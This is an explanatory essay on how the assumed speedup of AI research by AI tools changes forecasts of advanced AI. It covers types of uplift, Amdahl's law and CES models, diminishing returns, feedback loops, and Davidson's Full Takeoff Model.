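# How the assumed speedup of AI research by AI moves forecasts of advanced AI

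## What is the research speedup, and why do AI forecasts depend on it?

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI systems will reach a given level of ability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company or outdoing human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. Researchers at AI companies already hand much of their programming to AI, and the research speedup is the factor by which their research goes faster as a result. Faster research should bring advanced AI sooner, so a forecaster has to assume some value for the speedup, and leaving it out is the same as assuming a value of one, or no speedup.

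The speedup matters even before AI can do research alone. Several well-known forecasts include years of partial automation before the milestones they predict, when AI does some research tasks and people still have to do the rest. The more AI speeds up research during this period, the shorter the period will be.

### Forecasting from compute

Many timelines start from computing power, or compute. The oldest ones estimated how many operations per second the brain performs, then projected when computers would match it. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to the history in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much compute it would take to train a brain-like system. Cotra also allowed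 for better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips, and arrived at a median of 2050. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model later added the effect of AI on research.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software, where software includes both algorithms and data. If a new training method reaches the same ability with a quarter of the compute, a company that adopts it has four times the effective compute on the same chips.

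The forecast depends on how much effective compute a capability needs and how fast effective compute grows. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch's best guess for software progress is about 10x a year. Multiplying the two gives growth in effective compute of 50x a year, so a capability that needs 2,500 times today's effective compute would be two years away. But the software estimate is very uncertain, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x a year. At 2x, the same capability would be about 3.4 years away.

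The requirement is harder to estimate than the growth. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based its estimate on a trend in what AI systems can do instead of on the brain. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. An AI with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The group's December 2025 model related time horizon to effective compute, extended the trend until the horizon looked long enough for the milestone, and took the effective compute at that point as the requirement. The horizon needed remains a guess. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, wondered whether one month would be enough or whether it would have to be a hundred years.

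Extending the past trend to future dates leaves out two effects that Eli Lifland, another of the group's forecasters, described in an interview with Filan, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. Companies cannot keep expanding their chip supply and research staff at the present rate, which should slow the trend in a few years, while AI help with research could speed it up.

These forecasts repeatedly use two programming milestones, the superhuman coder (SC) and the automated coder (AC). The SC comes from AI 2027, a scenario that the group published in April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) requires that a company be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. The group later moved to the AC, which the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*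 (2026) describes as the point where a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AC is a somewhat weaker milestone, so part of the difference between the group's SC and AC dates comes from the change of milestone rather than a change in its views.

Neither milestone requires AI to choose good experiments or interpret the results. Forecasters still care about coding because they expect AI to automate it early, and because automating it would speed up the rest of the research.

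### Three quantities that share a name

"AI makes us three times faster" could refer to at least three things. Coding uplift is how many times faster AI assistance makes programming. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the value of everything a researcher does, including meetings and thinking. Software R&D uplift is how many times faster it makes software progress at a given supply of compute. Only software R&D uplift is a direct input to the growth of effective compute.

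A researcher might spend half of a 40-hour week programming and the other half deciding what to try, reading results and talking to colleagues. If an AI assistant lets her program eight times as fast, her coding uplift is 8x. If she did exactly the same work as before, the 20 hours of programming would shrink to 2.5 and the whole week's work would take 22.5 hours, a gain of about 1.8x. But she will probably do different work. Some of the freed time will go to experiments she could not have fitted in before, and some to things the project could do without, such as an interactive dashboard for her data that would have taken days to build by hand. The dashboard example comes from METR (2026), which surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about speed and value. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording. These are self-reported estimates,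 but respondents seem to distinguish speed from value.

Her employer gains even less. Better training methods come from experiments, which run on chips, and the assistant doesn't add any chips. If her colleagues also write their experiments faster, the queue for the chips gets longer.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated an uplift from the AI company Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that code and other work combine by the Cobb-Douglas formula, which is standard in economics and multiplies the inputs together after raising each to the power of its share. If AI helps only with code, researcher uplift is then 8^0.5, or about 2.83x. To estimate the uplift for the whole company, Kwa used a rough formula from the AI researcher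 Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45. With compute unchanged, the company's uplift is 2.83^0.55, or about 1.77x.

So 8x, 2.83x and 1.77x can all describe the same company in the same quarter. Only the 8x was measured, and the other two were calculated using assumed weights. The 8x counts lines of code, which may be wordier or less useful than the lines people used to write by hand.

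### A milestone ten years away

Suppose a milestone is ten years away at the present pace, with half of the progress coming from software and half from growing compute. Effective compute is the product of software efficiency and physical compute, so the two contributions add on a logarithmic scale. If software R&D moves u times as fast as it does at present, overall progress is 0.5 + 0.5u times as fast, and the milestone arrives in 10 / (0.5 + 0.5u) years.

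A constant uplift of 1.5x gives a rate of 1.25 and an arrival in eight years, while an uplift of 3x gives a rate of 2 and an arrival in five years. Both uplifts are within the range that serious people have proposed for some stage of automation, and choosing between them moves the date by three years even if forecasters agree about chips, algorithms and how hard the milestone is. Mixing up the kinds of uplift causes a larger error. A forecaster who entered Kwa's 8x for code would get an arrival in 2.2 years, instead of the 7.2 years given by the 1.77x that belongs in the formula.

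The even split between software and compute is a simplification, but it seems reasonable given Epoch's figures. If software contributes growth of 10x a year and compute 5x, software's share is about 59%, and the 3x case takes 4.6 years. Across Epoch's whole range for software progress, the 3x case takes between 4.1 and 6.2 years. A problem that is harder to resolve is that software and compute are not really independent, because some software improvements only help in large training runs, as Epoch points out.

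The example also leaves out diminishing returns to research, where each improvement tends to take more effort than the last. A constant uplift would therefore not keep software improving at the same faster rate, so eight and five years are both on the early side.

### Faster than what?

Every multiplier compares two situations, and people often state only one of them. METR's survey asked workers to compare themselves with a version of themselves without access to AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland called software R&D uplift the "AI R&D progress multiplier". They asked how many weeks of research without any post-2024 AI would equal one week with it, so their baseline includes the tools of 2024. Anthropic's code count compares one period with another.

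METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 does too. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. The gain over having no AI could be higher than 2x, because Anthropic's researchers already had some AI help in the earlier period, or lower, because causes other than AI contributed to the speedup.

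The ten-year example uses the present pace as its baseline, which already includes the effect of today's AI tools. Suppose those tools make software research 1.5 times as fast as it would be with no AI, and a forecaster expects the next generation to make it 3 times as fast as with no AI. That is only a doubling relative to today, so the overall rate of progress rises to 1.5 times the present pace and the milestone arrives in 6.7 years. Entering 3x would count today's speedup twice and give five years.

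The AI Futures Project's model made this kind of mistake. It used to treat the present pace of progress as roughly what people would manage without AI, which was a convenient approximation while AI helped little. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group explained that this had become increasingly false. It changed the code because the model would otherwise have underestimated how much effective compute was behind recent gains in time horizon, then applied the AI speedup on top, and so predicted AC too early.

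### The feedback loop

A constant uplift is also unrealistic because the uplift should rise on the way to the milestone. Better AI speeds up research, and faster research brings even better AI sooner, which speeds up research more. This feedback works in the opposite direction from diminishing returns.

In the ten-year example, if the uplift rises from 1x at the start to 2x at the milestone, in proportion to the distance covered, reaching the milestone takes 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9 years. The first half of the distance takes about four years and the second half a little under three.

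The forecast depends on how the uplift grows over time as well as on its final size. If the uplift jumps to 3x almost at once, the milestone is about five years away, but if it stays near 1x until just before the end, the milestone is nearly ten years away. Two forecasters can therefore agree on how much AI will speed up research once it can write all the code, yet differ by almost five years on when that will happen, because they disagree about how much partial automation helps before then.

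Writers often call the loop "recursive self-improvement", but they disagree about how strong it has to be to qualify. A research note by METR (2026) lists some who apply the term to any feedback and others who reserve it for growth without human help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the paper that the note introduces, defines a narrower idea, self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is enough to keep progress accelerating even if the human workforce, compute and every other outside input stop growing. The loop doesn't have to be that strong to shorten timelines to AC. Even a weak loop that would die out on its own brings the date forward while companies keep adding chips and people. The research speedup is the link from more capable models to faster algorithmic progress, which the METR note calls the most uncertain relationship in the whole calculation.

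### What a forecast date means

Once a forecaster has chosen a speedup, the public usually sees the resulting forecast as a single year, which can mean several things. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. The mode is the single most likely year, and it tends to come earlier. For example, Lifland's December 2025 forecast for AC gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032, and 90% by 2085. The probability is concentrated in the early years and spread thinly over later decades, so the mode can come well before the median.

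The year in the title of AI 2027 was close to the one its authors considered most likely for advanced AI. Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 by the time the scenario appeared. When the AI Futures Project released its new model, The Guardian, The Independent and other papers compared 2027 with a date from that model and reported the difference as a delay. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that the two dates were different kinds of estimate. The new date also came from Lifland's settings, which the website used by default, rather than Kokotajlo's.

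It was also a model output, the date a model calculates from its settings. Forecasters adjust that date for whatever the model leaves out to get their overall forecast. With Lifland's settings, the December 2025 model gave a median of late 2030 for AC. He moved his overall forecast to mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes he had not found and because it left out possible shortages of training data. The term "model output" is itself ambiguous, because running the model once with every parameter at its median can give a quite different date from the median of thousands of runs with varied parameters.

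Since August 2026, the group's stated forecasts have also assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Before that, some of its forecasters already assumed this, although the group's documentation implied the opposite.

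## Why does faster coding not speed up AI progress by the same amount?

When AI speeds up coding, AI progress usually speeds up by less, because coding is only part of a researcher's job, the supply of compute limits experiments, and research has diminishing returns.

### Amdahl's law

The first reason is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to explain why adding processors speeds up a program less than one might hope. If a fraction f of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times as fast.

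Suppose a researcher spends 40% of her time coding, and AI makes her coding 3x as fast. Her work now takes 0.6 + 0.4/3, or 0.733, of the time it used to, so she is 1.36x as fast. Suppose also that the speed of software progress is proportional to the square root of research labour, because experiments need compute too. Software progress is then √1.36, or 1.17x, as fast. If software accounts for half of all AI progress and growing training compute for the other half, AI progress overall is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.17, or 1.08x, as fast.

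These inputs are only illustrative, but with them, better coding tools would not change the result much. Even if coding took no time, the researcher would be 1.67x as fast and total progress would be 1.15x as fast. The same 3x speedup on 80% of her work would help more, making total progress 1.23x as fast. The range of tasks that AI can speed up soon becomes more important than how fast it does each one.

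Kwa uses a simplified version of Amdahl's law in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He treats the time AI spends on its share of the tasks, f, as negligible, so the speedup is 1 / (1 − f). Kwa guesses that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research work in January 2026, which gives a speedup of 1.33x to 2x.

Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same. But a researcher with a fast coding assistant could run more experiments and think less about each one, replacing some of the slow thinking with faster coding. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution. It is zero when inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, as in Amdahl's law, and rises as it becomes easier to replace one input with another. Inputs are called complements when the elasticity is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

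The Cobb-Douglas formula has an elasticity of substitution of exactly one. For the researcher in the example, it gives a speedup of 3^0.4, or 1.55x, which isn't far from the 1.36x under Amdahl's law. With a coding uplift of 100x, though, Amdahl's law gives 1.66x and Cobb-Douglas gives 6.3x. Strict Amdahl's law is probably too pessimistic for a single researcher's job. Kwa points out that under fixed proportions, people who used to code half the time could at most have doubled their code output, whereas Anthropic's code output rose eightfold.

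### From coding labour to research effort

The AI Futures Model falls between those two formulas. Like Davidson's Full Takeoff Model before it, it divides the work into many tasks that AI becomes able to do at different times. The labour on each coding task i is

Gᵢ = Hᵢ + ηᵢ × Cᵢ

where Hᵢ is human labour, Cᵢ is the compute that runs AI on the task, and ηᵢ is the amount of labour that each unit of compute provides. ηᵢ is zero until effective compute reaches the level the task requires, and then it grows as a power of effective compute. The share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. By default the curve levels off at 105% instead of 100%, which Kwa calls somewhat arbitrary. It ensures that AI can eventually do every coding task.

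The model then combines the tasks into total coding labour:

L = (average of Gᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2 by default

This is a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula with an elasticity of 1/(1 − ρ), or one third. Extra labour on one task therefore makes up only slightly for a shortage on another.

Suppose AI can do 60% of the coding tasks and supplies effectively unlimited labour on them. All the human programmers move to the remaining 40%, so each of those tasks gets 2.5 times as many people as before. Total coding labour rises to (0.4 × 2.5^−2)^(−1/2), or 3.95x, compared with 2.5x under Amdahl's law.

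Having 3.95 times as much labour speeds up work by less than 3.95x, because people and AI agents who work in parallel get in each other's way and wait for each other's results. The model converts labour to speed by raising L to a power λ, about 0.5 by default, which gives a speed of 1.99x in this case. This step often causes confusion because "2x uplift" can mean either twice as many programmers or programmers who are twice as fast. In this model, doubling the number of programmers makes the work only 1.41x as fast.

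Faster coding then meets experiment compute. The model calculates experiment throughput, the rate at which a company gets through experiments, with a second CES formula:

X = (α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × J^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155 in the median estimate

J is the coding speed, L^λ. K is experiment compute raised to the power 0.65, because doubling the chips less than doubles what researchers learn. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to coding. The elasticity of substitution is about 0.87, so coding and compute are weak complements.

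With equal weights and no new chips, a coding speed of 1.99x gives a throughput of 1.40x. Cobb-Douglas would give almost the same result. But the CES formula with equal weights limits throughput to about 87x, however much coding labour the company has.

The AI Futures forecasters are very unsure how high the ceiling is. Their 90% interval for the pace of research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2x to 201x. This matters well before the ceiling is reached, because even a forecaster who knew the exact coding speedup would be unsure how much research had sped up. If ρ stays at −0.155 and α changes to fit, doubling the coding speed speeds up research 1.07x at the low end of that interval and 1.46x at the high end.

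Progress also depends on how useful the experiments are, so the model multiplies throughput by research taste, which the AI Futures Project describes as skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. By default, researchers at the 99.9th percentile have 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. AI first raises average taste by replacing the weakest researchers, so the early effect is small. The effect could be large later, and a shortage of chips doesn't limit it, because taste multiplies throughput.

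A better training method doesn't improve a company's AI until someone trains a model with it. The AI Futures Project's original forecasting model left out this delay. In mid-2026 the project began to simulate the leading AI model's training run, which lowered the forecast probability of very fast progress after the Automated Coder (AC) milestone.

### Diminishing returns

If research effort rises by 40% and stays there, software improves 40% faster at first, but the speedup then shrinks. The AI Futures Model represents this with an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed for innovation in general. Software efficiency S grows at a rate of R × S^(1−β), where R is research effort and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. When β is above zero, the same effort produces a smaller percentage gain as the software gets better.

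By the equation, software depends on cumulative research, meaning all the research effort people have ever put in. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* points out that doubling the research workforce overnight doesn't double the level of technology by the next morning. Each doubling of cumulative research produces 1/β doublings of software. Economists call 1/β the returns to research. If β is 0.8, the returns are 1.25.

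Suppose cumulative research has been doubling every year. With returns of 1.25, software has been improving by 2^1.25, or 2.38x, a year. AI then permanently doubles research effort relative to what it would otherwise have been. In the table, cumulative research equals one at the moment of the change.

| Years after the change | Cumulative research without it | Cumulative research with it | Software advantage | Lead in time |
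|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.66x | 7 months |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 2.01x | 10 months |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 2.19x | 11 months |
| Many | – | Nearly twice as much | Nearly 2.38x | Nearly 12 months |

Software improves by 3.95x in the first year, 2.88x in the second and 2.59x in the third, with the yearly rate falling back toward the earlier 2.38x. The company ends up about one year ahead of where it would have been and stays there. It would pull further ahead only if the research speedup kept rising.

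The timelines model behind AI 2027 left this out. The AI Futures Project later explained that the model's equations implied that a permanent 2x uplift would permanently double the growth rate of software. With the numbers in the table, the software advantage after three years would have been 13.5x instead of 2.19x. The forecasters had not noticed the assumption, and correcting it was one of the changes that moved their forecast dates later.

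Returns of 1.25 have a different effect if AI does all the research. Better software then produces more research labour on the same chips, so effort rises in proportion to software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* shows that under these conditions software growth accelerates without limit if and only if the returns are above one. With returns of 1.25, each doubling of cumulative research makes effort 2.38x as large. The next doubling needs twice as much research but takes 84% as long (2/2.38). If the returns were 0.8, each doubling would take 15% longer than the last and progress would slow down.

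Partial automation does not meet Epoch's condition. While people still do part of the work, research effort rises less than proportionally with software, so returns somewhat above one are not enough to accelerate progress without new chips or staff. The size of the returns still determines how long the benefit of a given uplift lasts.

Nobody knows the returns well. Kwa's simpler model allows β to range from 0.3 to 1, which means returns between 1 and 3.3, and β is one of the two parameters that affect Kwa's dates most. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) blame the disagreement among experts mainly on a lack of strong evidence, because earlier studies of the returns used flawed data and models.

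### Does experiment compute limit the gain?

The best-known objection to large speedups was first made about research labour. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman (2025) noted that the AI 2027 forecast had AI research eventually going 2,000x as fast. He argued that a speedup that large is possible only if AI accelerates nearly every detail of the work. Besides coding, researchers collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and some of this will be harder to automate than the rest. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that are not accelerated limit how much faster the whole job can go. In Newman's experience, this often starts to limit gains at speedups as small as 2x.

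The AI 2027 forecasters had already answered a version of this objection. They argued that even if implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't speed it up at all, AI could still more than double the pace of progress by choosing much better experiments. Newman found this answer insufficient because it treats progress as the product of two factors, while research has many parts that don't compensate for each other so easily. He also expected AI to learn to choose experiments well long after it could implement them, because choosing well is an advanced skill.

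One of the forecasters replied that their analysis had accounted for the bottlenecks. Newman then conceded that his argument from Amdahl's law rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. He had read "superhuman AI researcher" more narrowly than the forecasters intended. They meant it to cover everything that researchers and engineers do to make AI better at AI research. If AI does all of that, no slower human work remains to limit the overall speedup.

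The concession seems right for the later milestones but doesn't help much with the earlier ones. People still have plenty of work to do until AI can do all the coding, and that period determines when AC arrives. Newman's point that experiment selection comes late also fits the AI Futures Model, where research taste contributes little at first.

Another commenter thought Newman had missed the stronger objection, that compute is limited. The commenter imagined a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times human speed, and expected mathematics to progress more than 1,000 times faster. Mathematical research is also varied work, so Newman's arguments should apply to it about as well as to AI research. The important difference is that AI researchers have to run experiments on a limited number of chips.

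How much that matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute. If the elasticity is well below one, a company that has vast amounts of AI labour but no more chips than before soon gets little from adding more labour. If it is above one, labour can go on replacing compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of compute to labour changed when labour became more or less expensive relative to chips. A large response would mean that companies can easily swap one for the other. Their basic formula assumes that the compute researchers need doesn't depend on the size of the leading models. This may well be wrong, because a method that works in a small model can fail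 in a large one, so they also fitted a version without that assumption.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven other economists, describes Whitfill and Wu's findings as inconclusive. Four companies are a small sample, and a company may buy chips for many reasons besides their price relative to salaries.

The same paper offers a more indirect way to estimate how much labour matters. A company that spends its money well spends on each input in proportion to how much that input contributes at the margin, so labour's share of spending should roughly equal its weight in research. The economists cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would suggest a weight of about 0.33. In Kwa's simpler model, labour's share is between 0.12 and 0.35.

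Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 applies to how fast people work, so it must be converted before it can be compared with Kwa's range, which applies to headcount. If the penalty for parallel work is a power of 0.5, as in the AI Futures Model, 0.55 for speed corresponds to about 0.28 for headcount, which is within Kwa's range. At a weight of 0.28, AI help equivalent to doubling the research staff speeds up research by about 1.2x, and help equivalent to ten times the staff speeds it up by about 1.9x.

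Such weights are useful near today's mix of labour and chips, but they are a poor guide to a company with a million AI researchers. Kwa assumes a Cobb-Douglas function, in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is one. Lifland told Kwa that the AI Futures Project had avoided this function because it implies that infinite compute would produce infinite progress, even with a fixed staff. Kwa finds that less implausible, and adds that the choice of formula doesn't affect the dates much because the ratio of labour to compute changes by only 10x to 100x in the simpler model.

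That is partly because AI never does quite all of the work in Kwa's model, whereas in the AI Futures Model it eventually does all the coding and the ratio can move much further. The dispute about elasticity therefore matters most for what happens after AC. Before then, the weight on labour matters more, though even that has only a modest effect on the date in Kwa's model because compute is also growing quickly.

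Companies might also find ways around a shortage of chips. Lifland expects them to move towards research that needs less compute once they have abundant labour, and more capable AI may get more from each experiment. Taking chips from final training runs would not help much, because those runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, by one estimate the economists cite.

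It should be possible to get better evidence. The economists suggest giving research teams at AI companies randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, although this would be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

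*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines the links to find when AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in outside inputs. The condition is that three numbers multiply to more than one: the returns to research, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to better software.

The economists measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They set the returns to research at one, because software efficiency and research inputs had both been tripling each year. A tenfold gain in effective compute adds about 15 points to the index. With those values, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point of capability raises research effort by at least 15%.

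To test whether uplift grows fast enough to reach the threshold, they compared two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and the later Claude Opus 4.8, which are 16 points apart. They assumed no uplift at the start and 4x at the end, a figure reported by Anthropic staff, which means uplift grew by 9% per point. To reach the threshold, uplift would have had to grow to roughly 10x over the same 16 points.

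Even 9% is probably too high. The economists think the 4x is very likely an overestimate, and it measures what people produce, while the threshold covers all research effort, including experiments. Applying Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 reduces 4x to 2.1x, or about 5% per point.

However, the threshold may also be too high. The tripling of software efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Epoch's newer best guess for all software progress is 10x a year. If research inputs were still tripling, the returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so the loop would exceed the threshold at 9% a point and miss it at 5%. But research inputs may also have been growing faster, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.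 The calculation is more useful for showing which numbers matter than for deciding whether the loop is already strong enough.

Passing the threshold would not guarantee a long acceleration either, because Amdahl's law applies to algorithms as well as to working hours. If two processes each use half of the compute in training and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training overall becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

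AI may be finding the easy improvements first. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and notes that several researchers describe AI's contributions so far as low-hanging fruit. If so, rapid early progress would overstate what the same agent could do next.

Whitfill and Cunningham do not consider the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming. In their METR note on the paper, they write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

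## How did partial automation bring the 2023 forecasts forward?

Cotra's 2020 report, usually known as Bio Anchors, projected that algorithms and chips would improve at steady rates, however capable AI became. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, presented in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), kept Cotra's estimates of how much compute advanced AI would need, but let AI speed up research before it became that advanced. The model's median date for AI that could do all cognitive work was ten years earlier than the Bio Anchors date, though only part of that difference came from partial automation.

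### From compute to automated tasks

Davidson mainly wanted to know how long AI would take to go from being able to readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating a task would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. There must also be enough computing power to run AI in the numbers needed to replace people. The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. Davidson thought that a single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and that by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

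The share of tasks AI can do depends on the effective compute of the largest training run. Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training AI that can do every cognitive task would take 10^36 floating-point operations (FLOP), and training AI that can do 20% of them would take 10^32. He called the ratio between the two the effective FLOP gap. Here it is 10,000, or four orders of magnitude.

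The model runs in small time steps. At each step, it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying the efficiency of the software, the operations a dollar buys, and the dollars spent. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do. The model then calculates how much research people and AI do together, and how much that research improves software and chips. Automation also makes the whole economy grow faster, which leaves more money for chips. The next step starts from the better software, the better chips and the larger budget. Davidson also assumed that investment would rise faster once AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, when investors and others would "wake up" to its value.

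### How automated tasks raise research output

As in Kwa's simplified version of Amdahl's law, automating a share x of research tasks multiplies output by at least 1 / (1 − x), because the people AI replaces move to the remaining tasks.

Output can rise further because companies can run many more AI workers than the number of people they replaced. Davidson combined the tasks with a CES formula, as the AI Futures Project later did, and its parameter ρ sets the strength of the bottleneck. With unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks, output is multiplied by

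1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ was −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. The table compares his range with the maximum at ρ = −2, the AI Futures Model's default for coding tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Minimum | Maximum at ρ = −0.5 | Maximum at ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 1.95x | 1.40x |
| 50% | 2x | 8x | 2.83x |
| 75% | 4x | 64x | 8x |

Davidson expected output to end up well above the minimum, because after the wake-up companies would spend heavily on running AI researchers.

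All of these figures measure the amount of research work. The pace of progress rises by less because of the penalty for parallel work. With the AI Futures Model's default penalty, automating half the tasks makes research 1.4 to 2.8 times as fast, rather than Davidson's 2 to 8 times, so his range isn't a software R&D uplift. Diminishing returns then reduce the gain over time.

The full model adds tasks that neither people nor AI can do, because they require equipment. In software research, experiment compute takes the place of equipment. For hardware research, Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI labour with no additional equipment would speed up progress about 100x. He also assumed that research was somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so by the time AI could do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it might already be doing 40% of those in AI research. This would make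 the speedup larger during the period he was studying.

### Measurements and guesses

Davidson's model calculates the research speedup from an assumed relationship between compute and automated tasks, and from a formula for output. Nobody had measured the speedup when he built the model. A different guess about either the relationship or the formula would have given a different speedup from the same historical data.

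Davidson used the data mainly to estimate the returns to research. He fitted growth equations to past spending and progress, and found that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had produced about five doublings in the number of operations a dollar buys. For software, each doubling of spending had produced about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, though he considered this estimate much less reliable. Most measurements in particular fields showed algorithms doubling in efficiency every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in assuming 2.5 years for the algorithms that advanced AI would need. Davidson called this assumption conservative, and noted that a faster rate would bring his dates forward by two to five years.

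He estimated future spending from historical comparisons, such as how quickly countries expanded munitions production in wartime. His only evidence for ρ came from economics and was weakly relevant.

The size of the gap was also a guess. Davidson's best guess was four orders of magnitude, a compromise between conflicting evidence, and he considered anything from about one to about eight plausible. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough to cross the gap, which would mean a factor of 90,000, or about five orders of magnitude. He got a much smaller estimate from comparisons of human brains. A brain 10% larger is associated with about five extra IQ points. He extrapolated "heroically" from this that a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points, which he thought would be enough. Depending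 on how training compute grows with brain size, that implies a gap of one or two orders of magnitude.

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objected to the compromise, arguing that much of this evidence shows how ability varies within one kind of task, while the gap depends on how much harder some tasks are for AI than others. Comparisons of brain size can at best give a lower limit on the gap. If several pieces of evidence each give a lower limit, the gap must be at least as large as the highest one, so averaging them gives too low an answer. The logic seems right to me, and it suggests that four orders of magnitude was too small.

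### How far the dates moved

With Davidson's best-guess inputs, crossing the gap took about 12 years if people did all the research and about 5 years with AI automation.

A simple calculation gives nearly the same answer as the full model. It assumes that AI's share of research tasks, x, rises evenly from 20% to 100% with each order of magnitude, and that progress is 1/(1 − x) times as fast as people alone could manage. On average, each part of the gap then takes 40% as long, so 12 years become 4.8. The first half of the gap takes 3.6 years instead of 6, and the second half takes 1.2 years instead of 6. The agreement with the full model is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out both diminishing returns, which slow progress, and the extra output from large numbers of AI workers, which speeds it up. Two thirds of the time saved comes after AI can do 60% of the tasks, a stage that measurements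 of AI tools in 2023 could not have tested.

Davidson compared his dates with those of Bio Anchors for three estimates of the compute needed:

| Operations needed, with 2020 algorithms | Gap | Bio Anchors | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 1,000x | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 10,000x | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 1,000,000x | 2062 | 2050 |

He attributed about six years of the shift to the speedup from AI systems that cannot yet do everything. Faster growth in spending on training runs accounted for about two more years, and other changes pushed the dates later. The comparison slightly understates the shift, because the Bio Anchors dates are for "transformative AI", which requires less than automating all cognitive work.

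The six years include the effects of faster chip progress and economic growth as well as faster software research. AI that automates ordinary work makes the world richer, which increases the money available for training. Software research alone probably accounted for less than six years, though Davidson did not give a separate figure for it.

The dates of 2043 and 2053 come from a different calculation, in which Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from Davidson's ranges. The median run reached full automation in 2043, compared with 2053 for Bio Anchors with the same estimates of the compute needed. The ten-year difference reflects automation, higher spending and the possibility of getting more out of a smaller model by running it for longer. Davidson found that the last of these alone brought his best-guess date forward by about five years. The runs gave a 10%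 chance of full automation before 2030 and at least a 10% chance that it would not happen before 2100.

### Why a wider gap brings full automation sooner

If the compute needed for full automation stays the same, widening the gap between automating 20% of tasks and automating all of them brings full automation forward in the model. AI reaches 20% with less compute, so it starts to help with research earlier, even though it then has further to go.

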